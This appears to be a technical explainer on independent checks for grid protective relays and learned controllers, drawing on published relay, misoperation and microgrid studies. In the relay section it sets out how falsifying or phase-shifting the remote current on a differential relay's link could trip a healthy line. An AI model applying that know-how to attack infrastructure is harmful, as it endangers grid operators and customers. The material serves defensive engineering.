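# Independent checks on protective functions and learned controllers in critical infrastructure

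## Protective functions, their errors and the idea of a second check

Power grids, water works and process plants contain protective functions, which are pieces of automatic logic that disconnect or shut down equipment when measurements show danger. For example, one protective function cuts the fuel to a boiler when the pressure passes a limit, and another disconnects a high-voltage line within a fraction of a second of a short circuit. Nobody approves these actions beforehand because the damage would happen before a person could respond.

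A protective function can err by acting when it should not or by failing to act when it should. Researchers have proposed adding a separate validation layer ("the check") that vets the function's decision before it takes effect and leaves the function's own limits unchanged. The idea also applies to learned controllers, whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of written rules. Most of the published experiments concern electrical relays, so this section starts with how a relay works and how often it errs.

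### Faults, relays and breakers

A fault is a short circuit or similar failure, such as when a tree touches a conductor or a cable's insulation breaks down. Current then flows where it should not, often at many times its normal level, burning equipment and lowering the voltage nearby until a circuit breaker, a heavy switch, interrupts it. The relay, today a small computer, controls when the breaker opens. It computes a quantity from measured currents and voltages, and if that quantity crosses a set limit, called the threshold, it sends the breaker a command to open, called a trip. Pickup is the moment when the measurements first meet the trip condition.

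Protective relays depend on a good deal of other hardware. NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, writes and enforces reliability standards for the high-voltage grid. Its definition of a protection system, given in *2023 Misops Workshop Presentations* (2023), includes communication links, current and voltage sensors, station batteries and control wiring as well as relays.

Important lines have several protective functions. An example line in NERC's *MIDAS In Depth Training* (2021) has current differential protection, distance protection in three zones, a scheme in which the relays at the two ends send each other permission to trip, and overcurrent protection both with and without a time delay. The slower functions serve as backup, waiting so that the main protection can act first and clearing the fault if it is still there. Relays at neighbouring substations can also provide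 backup, though they usually disconnect more of the grid than the fault required. The relay nearest the fault has to trip first, so engineers choose the limits and delays of neighbouring relays together in a coordination study.

Protection engineers judge the result on two conflicting qualities. Dependability is the likelihood that protection trips when it should, and security is the likelihood that it does not trip when it should not. (Defence against attackers is called cybersecurity.) A relay that trips at every flicker, or one that cannot trip at all, does very well on one of these qualities but is useless as protection.

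Of the two errors, WECC, which oversees reliability in the western part of the continent, treats a failure to trip or a slow trip during a fault as the more severe. According to WECC's *Reliability and Security Indicator Dashboard* (2026), the fault then stays on the system longer than the design allows, and remote protection has to clear it. The *2025 Misoperation Assessment* (2025) from ReliabilityFirst, WECC's counterpart for the Great Lakes and Mid-Atlantic states, describes such a failure in 2024. Protection did not disconnect a generator from a 345 kV system during a fault because somebody had left a mistake behind after work on the equipment. The failure could have damaged the generator, and it scored 0.94 on an impact scale with a maximum of 1.

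Unneeded trips can also cause harm. When a healthy line trips, its load shifts to neighbouring lines, which may have little spare capacity during a storm or another outage. According to NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025), 34 of the 60 transmission-related events that met NERC's reporting criteria in 2024 involved some protection error.

### The line current differential relay

A line current differential relay relies on Kirchhoff's current law, which means that the current entering an undamaged line at one end leaves it at the other. The relay sits at one end of the line, measures the current there, receives the far-end measurement over a communication link, and adds the two. Current flowing into the line counts as positive at both ends, so the two readings cancel when the line is undamaged.

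Saber, Refae and colleagues (2026), in *An AI-Based Supervisory Measurement Integrity Validation Layer for Cyber-Resilient AC/DC Protection*, take this relay as the thing to be checked, in a simulated microgrid (a small grid that can run on its own). Write I₁ for the local current and I₂ for the remote one. The relay computes a differential current D and a restraining current R:

D = |I₁ + I₂|

R = |I₁| + |I₂|

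It then computes a limit L, which rises with R along two slopes:

L = d + m₁R, if R ≤ b

L = d + m₁b + m₂(R − b), if R > b

The relay trips if D ≥ L. Saber and colleagues set d = 0.05 kA, b = 0.585 kA, m₁ = 0.2 and m₂ = 0.4. The limit L therefore starts at 0.05 kA and rises by 0.2 kA for each kiloampere of restraining current until that current reaches 0.585 kA, then by 0.4 kA per kiloampere.

The relay uses a restraining current because sensor errors grow with the current. Suppose a fault on another line draws 0.6 kA through this one, and the far sensor reads ten per cent low. The relay receives +0.60 and −0.54, so D = 0.06 kA. With a flat limit of 0.05 kA, the relay would disconnect a healthy line. With restraint, R is 1.14 kA and the limit L is 0.389 kA, so the line stays connected.

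The table applies the same settings to three situations. The currents are invented for illustration, and all values are in kA.

| Situation | I₁ | I₂ as received | D | R | L | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal load | +0.20 | −0.20 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.130 | no trip |
| Internal fault, fed from both ends | +0.40 | +0.30 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.213 | trip |
| Normal load, remote reading falsified | +0.20 | +0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.130 | trip |

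In the last row the line is healthy and the true remote current is still −0.20 kA, but an attacker on the communication link has multiplied the reading by −1. This is false-data injection, an attack that alters measurements on their way to the device that uses them. Solving D = L shows that smaller changes would also be enough at this load, either inflating the remote reading to about 1.8 times its true size or shrinking it to about 46 per cent. D also reaches the limit, even with both magnitudes correct, if the timing of the remote waveform is wrong by about 38 degrees of a cycle, or roughly two milliseconds. Saber and colleagues point out that attackers can find the relay's equations in manufacturers' catalogues, and that spoofing the GPS signal that synchronises the two ends has the effect of a phase shift. They assume that the local reading is safe because it travels to the relay over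 a short copper wire.

This is hard because +0.20 and +0.20 could also come from an internal fault, with each end feeding in 0.20 kA. The relay's inputs are the same in both cases, so no choice of d, b, m₁ and m₂ can separate them. In a grid fed by large rotating generators, a real fault would usually also cause a big jump in the local current. Inverters, the power electronics that connect solar panels and batteries, cap their output during a fault (at 1.5 times the rated current in the simulated microgrid), so the jump may be small. Separating the cases requires other information, such as the shape of the waveforms in the milliseconds around pickup.

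The equations also show a trade-off between dependability and security. A weak internal fault might draw only 0.10 kA while the line carries load, giving readings of +0.25 and −0.15 kA. D is then 0.10 kA and L is 0.13 kA, so the relay does not trip. Lowering d to 0.01 kA would reduce L to 0.09 kA, and the relay would trip. But it would also reduce the measurement error that the relay can tolerate at that load from 0.13 to 0.09 kA.

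Differential relays for direct-current lines omit the restraint and trip when D reaches a fixed fraction of the line's nominal current (0.2 in the same study).

### How often protection errs in the field

North American utilities report every misoperation, whether an unneeded trip, a failure to trip or a trip that comes too late. NERC counted 1,085 misoperations in 2024 against 19,370 protection operations, a rate of 5.6 per cent. The count was the lowest in five years, and the fall in the rate was statistically significant.

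Regional figures are more mixed. ReliabilityFirst's count of misoperations fell by just over half, from 277 in 2016 to 133 in 2024, but NERC found no significant trend in the region's misoperation rate when it compared 2024 with the previous four years. The count seems to have risen in 2025. ReliabilityFirst's *2026 RF Protection Workshop Presentations* (2026) mention increases that year and single out sensing circuits, communications and unknown causes for monitoring. In Texas the rate was 5.2 per cent in 2021 and 6.0 per cent in 2025, according to Texas RE's *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance*. For the Midwest, MRO's *2026 Regional Summer Assessment* (2026) gives 198 misoperations in 3,127 operations in 2025, or 6.3 per cent, slightly up on the year before but well below the 8 per cent or so of 2021 to 2023. WECC had 53 misoperations in 1,223 operations in the last quarter of 2025,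 or 4.3 per cent. Overall, protection errs about once in twenty operations, and the improvement up to 2024 may have stalled.

The split between unneeded trips and failures to trip matters more for designing a check than the total number of misoperations, but it is harder to find. NERC's assessment for 2024 reports misoperations by cause and region but does not give this split. Oak Ridge National Laboratory analysed NERC's misoperation data and found that unnecessary trips make up a substantial majority. WECC's figures for the quarter are consistent with this. Six of the 53 misoperations were failures to trip or slow trips during a fault, which WECC considered unusually many. WECC does not break down the other 47, but most were presumably unneeded trips.

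Protective functions make errors that a blocking check could prevent, but it is less clear whether the checks now available would prevent them, given what causes them. ReliabilityFirst attributed 44 per cent of misoperations in 2020–2024 to equipment, 39 per cent to people and 17 per cent to unknown or other causes. The human errors were wrong settings, faulty logic, design mistakes and maintenance errors, such as a test switch left open or settings loaded into the wrong relay. MRO sorts its 78 misoperations from summer 2025 into ten causes, none of which is falsified measurements. An attack could in principle be among the unexplained cases, but these figures give no evidence of one.

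The argument for a check against false data rests almost entirely on what an attacker could do rather than on past failures. Saber and colleagues cite the 2015 attack on the Ukrainian grid, which cut power to hundreds of thousands of customers, but those attackers opened breakers through the operators' own control software and did not need to deceive a relay. A check that recognised when there was no fault, whatever had caused the trip, would address a larger and better documented problem, but it would be harder to train because it would need examples of mis-set relays and failing sensors as well as attacks.

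### The validation layer

A validation layer is a separate component that checks a protective or control decision without changing the original thresholds. It comes in two main forms.

In one arrangement, a learned check reviews the trip decisions of a fixed relay. The relay runs its ordinary equations. When it picks up, the check examines the measurements around that moment and either confirms the trip, which opens the breaker, or blocks it. Saber and colleagues test this arrangement with a small neural network as the check.

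When a trip requires both the relay and the network to agree, the network can block the relay's trips but cannot add any, however good it is. Security therefore stays the same or improves, because a healthy line trips only if both components err. The network is meant to block false trips, but it may also block correct ones during a fault, and it cannot trip the line for a fault that the relay missed, so dependability stays the same or gets worse.

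A check that lets through an unneeded trip (a missed block) leaves the operator no worse off than having no check, but one that stops a needed trip (a wrongful block) introduces a new failure. Needed trips are also far more common than unneeded ones. NERC's 2024 figures imply some 18,000 correct operations that year, so a check on every relay that wrongly blocked one needed trip in a hundred would add about 180 failures to trip. This estimate is crude, since nobody proposes installing the same check everywhere, but it shows how accurate a check must be to do more good than harm.

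Saber and colleagues reply that if their check wrongly blocked a trip, backup protection would clear the fault after a modest delay. It often would, but the check mainly blocked trips for high-impedance faults, which draw little current. Their paper recommends differential relays partly because other relays cannot always detect such faults, so the backup may be weakest on the same faults as the check.

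The other form reverses the roles, with a fixed check vetting a learned controller that is new and poorly understood. At a water works, for example, a trained controller might choose pump speeds to save energy. A written rule calculates whether the proposed speeds would take the tank below a minimum level in the next ten minutes. If they would, the rule rejects them and hands over to a simple, well-understood fallback controller that may waste some energy but keeps the tank filled. An engineer can read the rule line by line, which is not possible with a neural network that vets a relay. However, the rule covers only the dangers that somebody thought to write down.

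### Why the thresholds stay where they are

Engineers are reluctant to correct a relay's false trips by changing its settings. Each limit and delay belongs to a coordination study, so making one relay less sensitive may cause a neighbour to trip first, and the study has to be redone. The utility has also tested and approved the existing settings. Fixed settings also make a decision easy to audit, because after an event an engineer can put the recorded currents into the equations above and reproduce the trip with a pocket calculator. The network in the microgrid study has 14,817 trained parameters, too many for anyone to reproduce its decisions this way. Keeping the thresholds fixed leaves at least half of the decision open to inspection.

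The field data add a practical reason for a check to leave the thresholds alone. In WECC's *2024 Misoperations Report* (2025), incorrect settings account for 41 per cent of the year's misoperations, the largest cause by a wide margin, and every change of settings is another chance to make that mistake. However, such a check does not correct thresholds that are already wrong. It also has its own settings, such as how confident it must be before it blocks, which somebody has to choose and keep track of.

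The main alternative to a blocking check is adaptive protection, which changes the relay's settings as the grid changes. For example, an overcurrent relay in a microgrid might be set to trip at three times the normal current. While the microgrid is connected to the main grid, a fault draws far more than that and the relay trips. Once the microgrid separates and runs on inverters that limit their output to 1.5 times their rated current, the same fault may never reach the relay's limit. Adaptive protection would lower that limit at the moment of separation. A blocking check would not help in this case because it can only prevent trips.

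The drawback is that the thresholds can now change during operation. Engineers can keep approval and audit manageable by preparing a few groups of settings in advance, with a coordination study for each, and letting the relay switch between them. Settings that software recalculates continuously are much harder to approve because there is no fixed list to study. In either case, the signal that triggers the change can fail, and an attacker can falsify it.

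Adaptive protection is useful when a relay's limits no longer fit the grid. A validation layer can help when the limits are sound but the inputs may not be. A microgrid with many inverters could well need both. Its designers would have to build and test the check under every group of settings, because lowering a limit changes which events reach pickup and therefore which events the check has to sort.

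## Choosing what the check may do and what it may share

The neural network that Saber and colleagues tested could only block trips. A designer could give a check less authority, so that it only warns an operator, or more, so that it can trip the line itself. This choice determines which errors the check can correct and which it can introduce. The designer must also decide how much equipment the check shares with the relay, since a fault in a sensor they share can produce the same error in both. Utilities already have some experience using simple checks without machine learning in several of these roles.

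### Warning an operator

The California Department of Water Resources designed a check that can only warn (Stewart, Jenkins and Dolezilek, 2012, *Case Study in Improving Protection System Reliability With Automatic NERC PRC-005 Inspection*). A separate controller reads measurements and self-test results from the relays at a hydroelectric plant (20 relays at the first site) and looks for readings that are inconsistent with each other. It has its own communication network and cannot send commands, so it can neither cause nor prevent a trip.

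A warning about a failing sensor might have prevented an outage at one of the department's pumping plants. On 3 May 2012 a relay at the Edmonston plant, which lifts water 2,000 feet over a mountain range, disconnected a healthy power transformer. A current transformer, a sensor that scales a large current down for the relay, had been failing, and a short circuit at a neighbouring substation then pushed the relay past its limit. Crews tested the power transformer, found no fault and put it back into service on 11 May. The department estimated the cost at $90,000, mostly for pumping at peak electricity prices. When its engineers later replayed the readings in a laboratory, the monitoring system flagged the sensor immediately. A modern digital relay given the same readings did not trip, so replacing the old relay might also have prevented the outage.

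A warning is enough for a defect that develops over days, but it comes too late for a bad measurement that arrives a few milliseconds before the trip.

### Requiring the check's permission

A hidden failure is a defect that has no effect until something else happens on the grid. *The Risk of Hidden Failures to the United States Electrical Grid* (Barnes, Mate and Tabarez, 2021) gives the example of a distance relay that should wait before tripping for a fault on the next line. If its timer is stuck closed, nobody notices until such a fault occurs. The relay then trips immediately, and the grid loses a healthy line as well as the faulty one. The paper cites an estimate that relay misoperations cause 70 per cent of the events in which two elements are lost.

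Phadke and colleagues proposed a remedy in 1996, in *Expose Hidden Failures to Prevent Cascading Outages in Power Systems*. According to Barnes and colleagues, a second device monitors the relay's input signals, and its output contact is wired in series with the relay's own, so current can reach the breaker's trip coil only when both contacts are closed. The microgrid study thirty years later used the same logic, with a neural network in place of the wired contact.

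Some relays contain a small check of this kind. A distance relay divides voltage by current to estimate how far away a fault is, so a lost voltage signal looks like a fault right next to the relay. Engineers can set the relay to trip the breaker only if an overcurrent detector also detects high current. If only the voltage signal has failed, the current is still normal, so the breaker stays closed.

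### Delaying a trip that the check does not confirm

Makers of line current differential relays have adopted a milder arrangement, in which an unconfirmed trip has to wait. *Communications and Data Synchronization for Line Current Differential Schemes*, by Kasztenny, Fischer and colleagues at the relay manufacturer Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories, explains why the wait is needed. A relay that sends its current readings to the far end every 4 milliseconds sends about 7.9 billion packets a year. An error-detecting code misses at most about one corrupted packet in eight billion. On a link with constant noise, however, the relay accepts roughly one bad packet a year, and a single one may be enough to trip a healthy line.

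Their solution is a disturbance detector that subtracts the value one cycle earlier from each measurement. The result is close to zero under steady load, even if the waveform is distorted, but changes immediately when a fault occurs. If the detector finds a disturbance in both the local and the remote measurements, the relay trips without delay. Otherwise, the relay waits two cycles (33 milliseconds on a 60 Hz grid) and trips if its trip condition still holds. By then a single bad packet is gone. If the detector misses a real fault, the relay still trips, but two cycles later.

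This supervision is an ordinary commercial feature. The *Grouped Elements* chapter of a GE relay manual also lists trip supervision among the uses of the relay's disturbance detector. *How Disruptions in DC Power and Communications Circuits Can Affect Protection* (Zimmerman and Costello, 2015) reports that differential schemes with disturbance detection switched on operate unnecessarily at a rate of 0.009 per cent a year, against 0.0333 per cent for digital relays in general. The two groups contain different kinds of relay, so the detector may not account for the whole difference. The paper also describes a false trip that disturbance detection would have prevented if it had been enabled. A failing optical transmitter filled a link with noise, and the relay tripped when a wrong remote current eventually passed the error check.

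A short delay can protect well against random errors. Eyasu, Le and colleagues (2013), in *Design and Application Considerations for User-Programmable Bits Over Protection Channels*, consider a trip command sent from one relay to another. If the receiving relay waits 4 milliseconds for a second identical message, the chance of acting on noise falls by a factor of about 16.7 million.

A delay does not help when the error outlasts it. Eyasu and colleagues describe a technician who replaced a card in a communication multiplexer while it was running. The mistake sent one relay's data back to it, so the relay counted its own current twice and tripped, much as it would have with the falsified reading in the earlier example. The local current had not changed, so a disturbance detector would have withheld confirmation, but the relay would still have tripped after two cycles. Checking the sender's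 address on every packet would have prevented the trip, but that feature was switched off in the relays. An attacker who keeps falsifying the remote current would also outlast a two-cycle delay.

### Adding a route to a trip, or taking a vote

A check can also have its own connection to the breaker, so either component can open it. Utilities often install two relays this way on important equipment because they fear a missed trip more than a false one. This makes missed trips rare, but each relay adds its own false trips.

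Voting is a compromise in which three devices monitor the same equipment and the breaker opens when at least two of them signal a trip. *Using Fault Tree Analysis to Evaluate Protection Scheme Redundancy* (Sandoval, Ventura Santana and colleagues, 2010) compared these designs for a transformer. A fault tree starts from an unwanted outcome and works back to the component failures that could cause it. The engineer adds the probabilities if any one failure is enough, and multiplies them if several must coincide.

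| Transformer scheme | Time unable to clear a fault, in millionths | Unneeded trips per million years of service |
|---|---|---|
| One relay | 1,807 | 4,981 |
| Two relays, either may trip | 163 | 9,946 |
| Two out of three | 370 | 2,999 |

Later papers, including one by Barnes and colleagues, report that voting cuts misoperations by a factor of three, which is the reduction relative to two relays in parallel. Compared with a single relay, voting reduced unneeded trips by a factor of only 1.7, but made the scheme about five times less likely to be unavailable during a fault. The extra equipment added $21,110 to a cost of $20,950.

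More thorough commissioning tests of the single relay did slightly better on unneeded trips, reducing them to 2,573. A utility worried mainly about unneeded trips should probably review its commissioning tests before buying two more relays.

Sandoval and colleagues recommend that the devices in a voting scheme be equally sensitive, because two less sensitive devices can outvote the one that has detected a weak fault. A learned check might therefore make a poor third voter. The network in the microgrid study mainly blocked trips for high-impedance faults, so if one of the two relays also missed such a fault, the other could not open the breaker.

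### Letting the trip happen and restoring afterwards

*Machine Learning Based Cyber System Restoration for IEC 61850 Based Digital Substations* (Park, Girdhar and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that lets the relay trip and investigates afterwards. The system runs in the control centre and collects voltages, phase angles, frequencies, trip signals and breaker positions from all 14 nodes of a simulated grid. A neural network then classifies the event as normal operation, one of ten types of fault or a cyberattack. If it detects a cyberattack, network switches cut off the compromised relay and connect a standby relay in its place.

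In the demonstration, false data imitating a short circuit made a relay open its breaker within three cycles, or 50 milliseconds. About three seconds later, the control centre identified the attack, isolated the relay and activated the standby, and the current returned to normal. The researchers then simulated a real fault to test the standby, which tripped within three cycles.

Three seconds is sixty times as long as the relay took, and the extra time lets the network use evidence from the whole grid. An attack on one substation's data does not disturb the voltage at neighbouring substations, as a real short circuit would. The network classified 99.75 per cent of cases correctly, but every simulated attack was confined to one substation, so the result does not cover attackers who can falsify data at several.

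If the network misclassifies a real fault as an attack, reconnecting the line puts fault current through it again. The standby relay should then trip, so the equipment takes a second shock. That is less serious than a blocking check's mistake, which leaves the fault connected from the start. But customers lose power for a few seconds after every false trip, and some effects are hard to reverse. A process plant may take hours to restart, and losing a heavily loaded line can overload others before anyone has diagnosed the trip.

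### The arithmetic with independent errors

Suppose a relay trips falsely in 2% of the disturbances that do not require a trip, and misses 0.1% of the faults that do. A check lets through 5% of the false trips and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the needed ones. These figures are invented, and I assume for now that the two components err independently.

If both must agree, a false trip requires an error in each:

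0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001

A needed trip now requires both to be right:

missed trips = 1 − (0.999 × 0.995) ≈ 0.006

False trips fall by a factor of twenty, and missed trips rise by a factor of six. Nearly all of the additional missed trips occur because the check wrongly blocks them.

If either component can trip on its own, the check has to run all the time, even when the relay has not picked up. If the check's error rates stay the same, the probability that at least one component trips falsely is 1 − (0.98 × 0.95) = 0.069. A trip is missed only if both components miss it, which has a probability of 0.001 × 0.005 = 0.000005.

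A vote requires a third device, here a second relay identical to the first. The two relays can err together, or either relay can err together with the check. The last row of the table is the sum of these three possibilities, corrected for the cases in which all three devices err.

| Arrangement | False trips | Missed trips |
|---|---|---|
| Relay alone | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Relay and check must agree | 0.001 | 0.006 |
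| Either may trip | 0.069 | 0.000005 |
| Two out of three (two relays and the check) | 0.0024 | 0.000011 |

Warning and later restoration leave the first row as it is, since the relay trips exactly as before. The result of a delay depends on how long the false readings last. If a share s of them disappear before the delay ends, the rate of false trips is

0.02 × (0.05 + 0.95 × (1 − s))

When every false reading is brief (s = 1), this equals 0.001, which is as good as requiring agreement. When half of them persist, it is about 0.0105, and when all of them persist, the delay has no benefit. Missed trips stay at 0.001 for every value of s, provided the fault outlasts the delay. However, 0.005 of the needed trips come two cycles late.

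The vote improves on the relay alone in both columns, but much of the improvement comes from the second relay. Among designs with one relay and one check, the choice depends on how often each kind of event occurs and how serious each error is. Field records suggest giving priority to preventing false trips, which made up 94 per cent of misoperations in a North American study from 2011 and 2012 that Eyasu and colleagues cite. But those records come from a grid whose protection already favours tripping, so they do not show that the grid could tolerate six times as many missed trips.

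### Unchanged thresholds, changed behaviour

Proposals for a validation layer often stress that it leaves the relay's thresholds unchanged. This is true, but it applies only to the settings, and readers can easily infer more from it.

Let A be the set of measurements for which the differential current D reaches the limit L, and let B be the set that the check accepts. The relay alone trips for everything in A. If the check must agree, the breaker opens only for measurements in both A and B, which is a smaller set even though the four settings that define A have not changed. If either component may trip the breaker, the set grows to include everything in A or B.

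In the earlier example of an internal fault, D was more than three times L, so the relay would trip according to its equations alone. With a blocking check installed, the line may stay connected. Neither the relay's settings file nor a coordination study based on it would show this. A check that delays the main relay's trip by two cycles causes a similar problem, because the delay uses up part of the time that backup protection waits.

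A utility that adds a blocking check has therefore changed its protection and should review the check as it would review new settings. This weakens one argument for leaving the thresholds alone, which is that doing so avoids repeating the approval work. That argument holds fully only for a check that cannot affect the trip.

The check can also have hidden failures. If its output sticks at "block", nothing may happen for months because the relay never picks up, but when a fault occurs, the breaker stays closed. An output stuck at "allow" is less dangerous but may go unnoticed for even longer, since the relay works as it did before the check existed.

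Protection engineers have met this problem in schemes where the relays at the two ends of a line exchange signals. Barnes and colleagues describe one design in which the far relay sends a blocking signal only when it detects a fault outside the line. If the channel has failed, nobody finds out until such a fault occurs and the healthy line trips. In another design, the far relay sends a tone continuously and changes its frequency to allow a trip, so a failed channel is noticed immediately. A check should likewise send a regular signal to show that it is working. It also needs periodic tests of both of its possible decisions, because a device can keep sending that signal while its decision is stuck.

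The designer must also decide whether the relay may trip when the check produces no output. If the relay may trip, a failed check leaves the utility with its original relay, but otherwise a failed check disables the protection. Kasztenny and colleagues chose to allow the trip in a related case. Their detector disregards the remote current and allows the trip when that current is too small to judge, perhaps because the far breaker is open.

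Missing signals during a restart need particular care. Zimmerman and Costello describe a relay that received its breaker's position over a fibre link. After a restart, the relay began running its logic before the link was back and treated the missing position as "open". Because current was flowing through a breaker it took to be open, the logic declared a breaker failure after nine cycles and shut down a section of the substation. The link came back at about cycle 22. Zimmerman and Costello recommend keeping such logic inactive until the relay has confirmed that the link is working.

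### Errors that reach both components

The figure of 0.001 for false trips assumed that the check errs independently of the relay. Now suppose that 30 per cent of the relay's false trips come from a measurement error that also leads the check to accept them. The check still lets through 5 per cent of the rest:

0.02 × (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.05) = 0.0067

Because of the shared error, false trips have fallen to only a third of their original rate instead of a twentieth, while missed trips are still about six times as common as with the relay alone. A check that was more accurate on the other false trips would hardly help, because the shared error alone produces a false-trip rate of 0.006. If the check let through only 1 per cent of the others, the total would be 0.0061.

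This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats two supposedly independent components, and it affects the other arrangements too. If the same measurement error reaches all three voters, the vote's false-trip rate rises from 0.0024 to 0.0076. Where either component may trip, the concern is faults that both miss. If the check is certain to miss 30 per cent of the faults that the relay misses, the rate at which both miss a fault rises from 0.000005 to about 0.0003, roughly sixty times higher.

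In the transformer study's voting scheme, two of the three relays share current transformers and a battery, so a failure there removes two votes at once. Of the 370 millionths of unavailability in the table above, 210 come from the shared sensors, their wiring and the battery, and the remaining 160 from breakers that fail to interrupt the current. The relays add almost nothing. The shared parts also explain why unneeded trips fell by so little. In the single-relay scheme, these parts account for 2,682 of the 4,981 unneeded trips. If they fail at the same rate in the voting scheme, they cause nearly nine-tenths of the unneeded trips that remain.

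People can also be a common cause of failure. When Sandoval and colleagues added common-cause failures to the scheme with two parallel relays, its unavailability rose from 163 to 668 millionths. In *Line Protection*, a companion study of transmission lines, Schweitzer, Whitehead and colleagues give a fault tree that Zimmerman and Costello reproduce. In it, errors in settings or design that affect both relays contribute 500 millionths, while hardware or firmware failures in both contribute only 5. These are engineers' estimates, but the ratio of a hundred to one suggests that adding a second relay helps little if the same person sets both from the same wrong drawing.

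Programs written by separate teams can still fail on the same inputs, because people working separately tend to find the same parts of a problem difficult. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification. The program had to decide, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million test cases. Most versions were very reliable, but in 1,255 cases two or more failed together, far more than independent failures would have produced.

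The experiment shows that separately written programs cannot be assumed to fail independently, so multiplying their failure rates as if they did is not justified. Separate development may still be useful, since the versions also failed on different inputs.

Some utilities use relays from different manufacturers to avoid common defects, but Sandoval and colleagues argue for identical relays because staff who must learn two products make more mistakes with the settings. In their model, mixing manufacturers raises unneeded trips from 9,946 to 11,196. But they assumed the higher rate of settings errors that produces this result, and most of them work for a company that sells relays. Their point about workload is still reasonable. They also found that thorough commissioning tests are a cheaper remedy, cutting the unavailability of the two-relay scheme with common-cause failures from 668 to 213.

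### What the check may share

A check that shared nothing with the relay would need its own sensors, wiring, battery and communication link, which few utilities would pay for. The practical task is to list the parts the two share and work out which errors each one can hide from the check.

| Shared part | What the check may then fail to catch |
|---|---|
| Current or voltage sensors | A failing, saturated or miswired sensor, since both components receive the same wrong reading |
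| Communication link | Remote readings that are corrupted, misdirected or falsified |
| Clock | A timing error that shifts the two ends' waveforms against each other |
| Processor | A crash, a memory fault or an overload that stops or corrupts both |
| Power supply | False readings during a voltage dip or restart, or the loss of both components |
| Training data, or the grid model behind it | Situations that the data leave out or label wrongly |
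| Design team | A misunderstanding that both designs contain |

How much a shared sensor matters depends on how the check uses its readings. Barnes and colleagues discuss a supervisory system that compares a relay's readings with those of a separate meter. If both devices use the same current transformer, the comparison can reveal a defect in the relay's input circuits but perhaps not one in the transformer. A check that compares several sensors can detect a fault in one of them. The Californian system takes all its data from the relays and still identified the bad sensor, because its readings differed from the others'.

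Duplicate power supplies can share a weakness even when they are physically separate. During the North American blackout of 2003, operators lacked up-to-date information partly because a remote terminal, which sends a substation's data to the control room, had shut down. Zimmerman and Costello report that both of its power supplies failed because neither met the industry's insulation standard.

Parts of a relay can also lose power at different times. In another of their cases, engineers switched off a relay during commissioning, and its measuring circuit stopped a few milliseconds before its processor. The last, meaningless readings registered as a fault current, and the processor issued a trip command. A check running on that processor would have received the same readings. A separate check with its own measuring circuit would have avoided them, but it could still have the same flaw if the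 same people designed it.

Training data can matter even when a relay runs on fixed equations, because engineers may use one computer model of the grid both to choose the relay's settings and to generate the check's training examples. If the model overstates the current that inverters supply during a fault, the relay will not be sensitive enough, and the check will have been trained on higher fault currents than those that occur on the real grid.

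Designers must also decide whether a check may use results that the monitored system has already computed. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) derives a rule for self-driving cars in which a simple, verified obstacle detector supervises a learned one. It represents the software as a network of arrows that show where faults can spread. The verified detector may use another output of the learned system, such as the position of the lane markings, if no chain of arrows connects that output with the learned obstacle detector. It may not use anything that feeds the learned detector, because one fault could then corrupt both detectors.

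The disturbance detector in a differential relay follows this rule in one respect. The relay must align the local and remote currents in time before it adds them. Kasztenny and colleagues take the detector's local signals from a point before the alignment, so an alignment error does not affect those signals.

However, the rule does not cover shared inputs. Lane detection and obstacle detection count as independent because neither feeds the other, even though both use the same sensors, and the analysis assumes that the sensors never fail. In a substation, that assumption would exclude many of the errors that a check is supposed to catch. A designer who borrows the rule should also trace every input to its source and look for any that are shared.

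### Checks that use other measurements

The most direct way to catch a bad measurement is to compare it with a different one. In *The future of electrical power grid protection*, Bobcek, Bencsik and colleagues propose a central computer that receives voltages from the relays over the substation's fast network, and from inverters and smart meters over a separate, partly wireless one. If the two differ by less than a limit of 2 to 5 per cent of the nominal voltage, the computer may change relay settings or order trips itself. Otherwise, it loses that authority and the relays go back to their own conservative settings.

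Reverting to the relays is a sensible response to a mismatch, but unlike a pure validation layer, this design also changes thresholds when the data pass. The second path is slow, with delays of up to seconds, so it suits overloads and gradual voltage changes better than short circuits. The evidence is also thin, because the proposed check is meant to handle voltages above 252 V on a low-voltage circuit, and the highest voltage in the simulation was 245 V.

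State estimation makes wider use of redundant measurements by finding the substation state that best fits all the readings and then testing how well each reading fits. Suppose four lines meet at a busbar, the conductor that joins them. Their currents must add up to zero, with flow towards the busbar counted as positive. The true values are +0.50, −0.20, −0.20 and −0.10 kA, but the last sensor reports −0.30 kA, so the readings sum to −0.20 kA.

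With equally accurate sensors, the best fit spreads this mismatch evenly and changes each reading by 0.05 kA. If a typical sensor error is 0.01 kA, each adjustment is five times that size. The usual test squares these ratios and adds them:

4 × 5² = 100

Ordinary sensor errors would produce a sum above 3.84 only one time in twenty, so something is clearly wrong. But all four readings needed the same adjustment, so the test cannot show which one is false. Identifying the bad sensor takes more measurements or equations, such as a second sensor on one of the lines or a model that relates currents to voltages.

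Barnes and colleagues describe a scheme by Albinali and colleagues (2016) that applies this idea to protection. Measuring devices close to the sensors send data to an estimator that models the whole substation as conditions change. When a measurement fails the test, the estimator discards it and recalculates. This goes further than blocking a trip, because the scheme can still detect a fault from the remaining data.

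For line protection, though, the estimator needs fast measurements from the far end. Local busbar readings could confirm that the local current is +0.20 kA, but Saber and colleagues already treat that reading as trustworthy, and the remote reading is the one in doubt. If the far-end measurements reach the estimator over the same link as the relay's data, an attacker on that link may be able to falsify all of them.

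## Building a learned check for a relay

Saber and colleagues built their check using only the local and remote currents that the relay already receives, without voltages, extra sensors or a model of the grid. Their April 2026 study covers the whole process from the assumed attack to the test results, so much of this section follows it. Other researchers have tried different inputs and training data for the same job.

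### The assumed attacker

The check is meant only to stop an attacker from disconnecting a healthy line. As in the earlier example, the attacker can falsify the remote current measurement, on one or more phases, but not the local one. The attacker might get in through a radio or microwave link, or through a router or switch along the path.

Saber and colleagues leave out attacks that cut the communication link, because modern relays have spare links and can detect a lost one. They also leave out attacks that hide a real fault, arguing that a remote attacker cannot predict when a fault will occur and will not want to stay on the link for long. A patient attacker might wait on the link anyway, but a blocking check cannot help with a fault that the relay misses.

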